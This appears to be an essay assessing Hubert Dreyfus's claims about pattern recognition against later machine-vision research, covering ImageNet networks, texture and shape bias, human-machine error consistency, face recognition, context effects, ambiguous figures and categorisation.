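By 1988 Dreyfus had become much friendlier to networks. Hubert had relied on Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* in 1972, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus complained that it "suggests much more than it actually demonstrates", because its proofs covered only networks with a single layer. They thought Rosenblatt's approach had never really been refuted. But they also suggested that networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

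Their main worry was generalisation. A network has to treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same type. Dreyfus illustrated this in 1992 with a story about an army project to find tanks in a forest. The network did well, but then someone noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows.

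Dreyfus gives no source for the story, but Brendel and Bethge documented a very similar case. BagNet often identified a tench, a large freshwater fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. Nothing in the training indicated that the fingers were not part of the fish.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the size, layout and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could move and be injured. In 1992 Dreyfus added that it would have to pick out the features that matter to human beings, based on both long experience and what had just happened. Otherwise it could not have expectations or notice when something expected was missing.

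The Toronto network had no body or needs, but it still generalised to photographs it had never seen. Dreyfus wrote that people see symmetric objects as similar "thanks to our bodies", and that we would call a system stupid if it kept treating mirror images as different things. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton dealt with mirror images through the training data. They cut slightly different squares out of each photograph, added the mirror image of each square, and gave them all the same label.

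Dreyfus could reply that the designers had then supplied the intelligence themselves, which was another of his complaints. He has a point, because the design of a convolutional network assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a filter useful in one part of a picture will be useful elsewhere. People also chose the categories and labelled the examples, and the network learned their mistakes along with their knowledge. If the test labels were as faulty as the validation labels that Volkov and colleagues checked, the 2015 winner must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for at least 8 per cent of the pictures.

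But children also learn the names of things from other people, and they can still recognise a dog. How a machine acquired an ability is a separate question from whether it has it. The complaint is stronger when circumstances change, because the contest fixed 1,000 possible answers in advance, and a network trained for it had no way to give an answer outside that list, even if a new situation called for one. Dreyfus had always expected networks to do better when a designer settled in advance what counted as a reasonable answer, but he had "toy problems" in mind, and classifying a million photographs from the web is not a toy problem.

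### Refuted or vindicated?

One argument that ImageNet refuted Dreyfus is that he said digital computers could not deal with varied and distorted patterns, and digital computers later did. Even the older methods went further than he expected. Before neural networks became dominant, the best large-scale systems mostly counted small local features without regard to their arrangement, and Brendel and Bethge report that these systems reached up to 75 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

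His defenders can argue that those older methods seemed to be near their limit, since the best 2012 entry from any team other than Toronto's was no better than the 2011 winner. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that most vision researchers had believed in careful design by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They concluded that learning beats programming on complicated tasks that require combining "many different, noisy cues", which is close to Dreyfus's view of fringe consciousness.

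By 1992 Dreyfus had adopted the more charitable reading himself. He described his work since 1965 as a series of attempts to justify one intuition, that AI built on symbols and rules would eventually fail, and he said that computers simulating neural networks did not belong to that programme. This account is too generous to his earlier forecast, which was about digital machines in general, because it would mean that the Toronto network did not count against him.

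Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also disputed Dreyfus's later denial that he had claimed AI's achievements were impossible. They thought his 1965 paper strongly suggested a limit to progress. They otherwise praised him highly, calling his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for an outsider with no expertise in computing and crediting him with seeing the importance of context and of unconscious processes in recognising objects. They thought his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes, and noted that computers had since beaten everyone at chess, produced understandable translations and won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They did not discuss image recognition.

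They judged that Dreyfus was often "right for the right reasons", but for pattern recognition this is only half true. He was right that programmers would not manage to write down what people see in a face or a dog. But he blamed the endless growth of lists and the circularity of context, and neither turned out to be the obstacle. Looking back on the disappointments of the 1980s, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton said that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Papert was closer to right when he complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers.

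## Machine vision tested against Dreyfus's four conditions

Most ImageNet photographs show their subject clearly, so recognising them is easier than meeting Dreyfus's four conditions. He said people recognise patterns despite distortion, by traits too fine and numerous to list, in light of context, and by similarity to typical examples. Researchers have since compared people and machines on tasks close to each of these conditions, though some of the comparisons are much better than others.

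Dreyfus's forecast was about how well machines would perform, so accuracy is enough to test it. Testing his account of human perception requires checking whether people and machines get the same pictures wrong. A machine that is as accurate as people but fails on different pictures is probably using different cues, so its success is little evidence about how people see. Shared mistakes would be some evidence, though not proof, that the brain computes something similar.

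Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. Two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on at least 90 per cent of pictures, even if they never get the same picture wrong. Chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent. Researchers therefore use error consistency, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 if both observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

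### Distortion, noise and the essential

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks treat shape or texture as essential when they identify an object. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for a 50-layer residual network and 42.9 per cent for the Toronto network.

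The cause was largely the training pictures. In ordinary photographs, elephant skin reliably indicates an elephant, so a network can rely on it. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer indicated the object. The same residual network, trained on these pictures, classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. BagNet, which ignores how its image patches are arranged, could not adapt. With patches 9 pixels square, its top-5 accuracy was 70 per cent on ordinary ImageNet but only 10 per cent when trained and tested on the repainted version.

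In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed how much the elephant-skinned cat proves. They pointed out that the borrowed texture also filled the background, and that people answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, an older residual network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the same design with modern training and 76 per cent for people.

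Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replied in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. When they compared blurred and warped pictures that had lost similar amounts of information about the category, all five convolutional networks again depended more on texture. The original pictures have problems too, because the 88 people tested by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* often disagreed about which texture they were looking at. The explanation is still open, but the older networks clearly differed from people, and this difference also appears with Burgert's shuffled pictures, which don't combine one object's shape with another's texture.

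Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, come closer to human results on the original test but do not match them. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that most of these models chose the shape 53 to 74 per cent of the time.

A preference for texture need not make a machine less accurate, and the results for accuracy are much better. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and several kinds of noise. The best models beat people on most of the sets. Four of the models show how little accuracy has to do with making human mistakes:

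| Model | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto network | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| 50-layer residual network | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| CLIP (400 million captioned pictures) | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student (300 million pictures) | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student, a convolutional network from Google, was nearly twice as accurate as the Toronto network, but its mistakes were hardly any more like people's. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, was less accurate than Noisy Student, but its mistakes were the most like people's.

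The machines' lead was open to doubt because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and models trained on huge collections from the web may have met similar distortions before. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems, at least in part. It introduced six distortions that were unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and gave 19 people two and a half seconds per picture. The best model far outscored the best person on three of the distortions. The other three were about even, although people beat every model on the most severe version of one of them. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4.

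Dreyfus's forecast has therefore failed on artificial distortion, although machines and people still make different mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on distortions of similar difficulty for human viewers. Models trained on pictures and language together had the most human-like pattern of errors, but none matched people nearly as closely as people matched one another.

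Machines do worse when the picture is clean but something inessential points to the wrong answer. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19 per cent wrong at places used in training and 41 per cent wrong at new places in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8 and 20 per cent, but the rate at new places was still more than double. So the scenery was probably not the only problem, and lighting or camera angle may have mattered too.

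Larger models are still misled by incidental cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of 15 models got only 37.1 per cent right, partly because the questions came from a model's known mistakes. *CueClash* (2026) tested more recent models on how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space. GPT-5.5 was right 96 per cent of the time when a cue in the flat picture agreed with the true arrangement, but its accuracy fell by 35 percentage points when the cue was misleading. Judging positions differs from naming objects, but both require ignoring incidental features of the picture.

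### Faces and artistic styles

Dreyfus gave the human face and artistic style as examples of patterns with traits too fine and numerous to list, and he was very wrong about faces.

In 2018, Jonathon Phillips of NIST, the US standards agency, and his colleagues published *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They chose 20 very difficult pairs of photographs and asked 184 people to rate how likely each pair was to show the same person. The score is the chance that a pair showing one person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The median was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for professional forensic examiners, who had three months and their usual tools. The best of the four convolutional networks tested scored 0.96.

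In the same study, averaging the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm gave better results than averaging those of two examiners. Averaging helps most when the two judges make different mistakes, so the algorithm probably erred on different pairs from the examiners.

The examiners' test used photographs of strangers, and people are surprisingly poor with unfamiliar faces. Most of us are far better with the faces of friends, which we recognise in bad light and after a change of hairstyle. Recognising friends is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind. A machine can also learn from many pictures of the same person, but the test did not compare people and machines on familiar faces.

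Face searches provide a more direct test of Dreyfus's worry about the size of the search. In 2018 NIST also tested how well programs could find a person in a collection of 26.6 million portraits, and the best program failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches. Such programs turn each face into a list of numbers, none of which stands for a named trait, and look for the nearest list. With 512 numbers per face, a common size, comparing one new face with the whole collection takes about 13.6 billion multiplications. A modern graphics chip can do that in well under a second, so the search is manageable even with a long list of traits.

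A program with high average accuracy can still perform worse on some groups of faces. NIST reported in 2019 that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Programs from Asian developers often showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training pictures caused it. People also find faces from unfamiliar groups harder to recognize, so this weakness is at least similar in kind to ours.

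The evidence on artistic style is thinner. In 2016, Wei Ren Tan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on paintings from the WikiArt website. It named the right artist out of 23 about 76 per cent of the time and the right style out of 27 about 55 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time on either task, so the network had learned a good deal about style. But art historians did not take the same test, so we cannot tell whether the network matched them.

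The repainted ImageNet photographs are indirect evidence that networks can represent style. The program that made them copied the look of a painting onto a photograph by matching statistics of a network's features. The result has the painting's brushwork and colours, so those features must carry much of what we notice as style, though not necessarily what a connoisseur notices.

### Context and ambiguous figures

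Dreyfus's chief example of context was Pudovkin's film, in which viewers read different feelings into the same blank face. Film scholars call this the Kuleshov effect, after Pudovkin's teacher. The original footage is lost, and attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley recreated the sequence for students in 1992 and did not find the effect. Daniel Barratt and colleagues used more sequences and several faces in 2016, and their viewers tended to choose the emotion that suited the scene. The effect seems to be real, but weaker than in the story Dreyfus repeated.

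Programs can also use a scene to judge a person's emotion. In 2017 Ronak Kosti and colleagues trained a network on everyday photographs of people whose feelings human viewers had labelled. The network did better when given the whole scene along with the person than when given the person alone, though this does not show that machines judge expressions in context as well as people do.

Machines can misjudge which objects are in a photograph by relying more on context than on what the photograph shows, whereas Dreyfus expected them to fail because they could not take account of context. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 50 questions about whether a photograph contained an object that suited the scene, such as a bat on a baseball field. GPT-5 got them all right. When asked about other objects in the same photographs, which were either present but unexpected or absent but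 likely, it scored about 61, where guessing would give about 50. It missed a prominent train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. On a larger set of 2,000 such questions, the best model scored just under 80. People also find objects harder to recognise in unexpected places, though few would miss a prominent train.

Ambiguous figures come closer to his point that the parts depend on the whole. In the duck-rabbit drawing, the same two shapes can be seen as a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears. Both readings are correct, so these figures test whether machines settle on one the way people do. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024) tested 12 models on 29 such pictures. Most of the models strongly favoured one reading, and rewording the question could change which one.

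Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, looked more closely at five small open models. Turning the duck-rabbit slightly changed the models' answer from duck to rabbit. Adding the words "It's Easter" also made "rabbit" more likely, just as people are more likely to see a rabbit at Easter, but it did not make the models report a rabbit in an ordinary picture of a duck. To check that the models had not just memorised a famous drawing, the researchers generated 50 new duck-rabbits, and turning most of these also changed the answer from one animal to the other. The models almost always named both animals when a duck and a rabbit stood side by side, but seldom when one drawing could be either.

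This closely resembles what people report. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined the internals of a similar model and found that for 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures, the part that processes the image had features for both readings active at once. The choice between them came later, in the part that produces words. A program can therefore leave the parts of a picture undecided until something else settles the whole, which Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do. The likeness has limits, because a person who keeps looking at the duck-rabbit will see it flip back and forth, while these tests recorded single answers.

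### Typical examples and family resemblance

In *Capturing Human Categorization of Natural Images by Combining Deep Networks and Cognitive Models* (2020), Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths tested something very like Dreyfus's paradigm cases. They had more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, frogs and ships. People disagreed about some of the photographs, and the researchers tried to predict how their answers would divide.

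The researchers used a network's features to place each picture in a space with many dimensions. One kind of model represented each category by a single central point, its most typical member, and treated a category as less likely the further the picture lay from that point. Another kind compared the picture with every stored example. Both predicted people's answers well, and the simpler, single-point model did about as well as the other.

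This evidence supports Dreyfus's description of people but counts against his conclusion about computers. Categories do seem to have typical members at their centre and doubtful cases further out, but a computer can represent this structure as distances between lists of numbers. However, the researchers adjusted how much each feature counted in the models to fit human answers, and a close fit to people's choices does not prove that people compute distances.

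Likeness can also be tested without categories, by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. The answer shows which two seemed most alike. Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such choices from language models and vision-language models in 2025, covering 1,854 objects. The dimensions that explained the models' choices were mostly easy to interpret and resembled those that explain people's. However, Florian Mahner and colleagues, also in 2025, found that people's choices depended mainly on what things are, such as whether they are animals or food, while an ordinary image network's choices depended more on how things look.

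Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues showed in the same year that training can reduce the difference. They adjusted one model to match human odd-one-out choices, used it to generate a much larger set of humanlike choices, and trained other networks on those. The networks' similarity judgements became more like people's, and the networks got better at learning new categories from a few examples. So the human way of grouping things may be useful to a machine, as Dreyfus believed, but the machine can learn it from examples of human judgement.

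Bongard problems test a related ability. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised them in the 1960s as a challenge for machine vision. The solver sees six drawings on the left and six on the right, and has to say what distinguishes the two groups. For example, the shapes on one side may all be convex, or each may contain a smaller copy of itself. Programs did badly on these problems for decades. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that expresses its ideas both in ordinary language and as short computer programs. The system is the first known to exceed average human accuracy.

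The result has limited bearing on family resemblance, because every Bongard problem has a rule that all the drawings on one side obey, and Wittgenstein's point was that a family need not have one. It is more relevant to Dreyfus's ballpoint pen example, because a solver cannot know in advance whether size, number or position will matter and has to work out which traits count for each problem. A fixed list of traits would not be enough for that, but a digital computer now does it better than the average person. An average score does not show whether the system fails on the same problems as people do.
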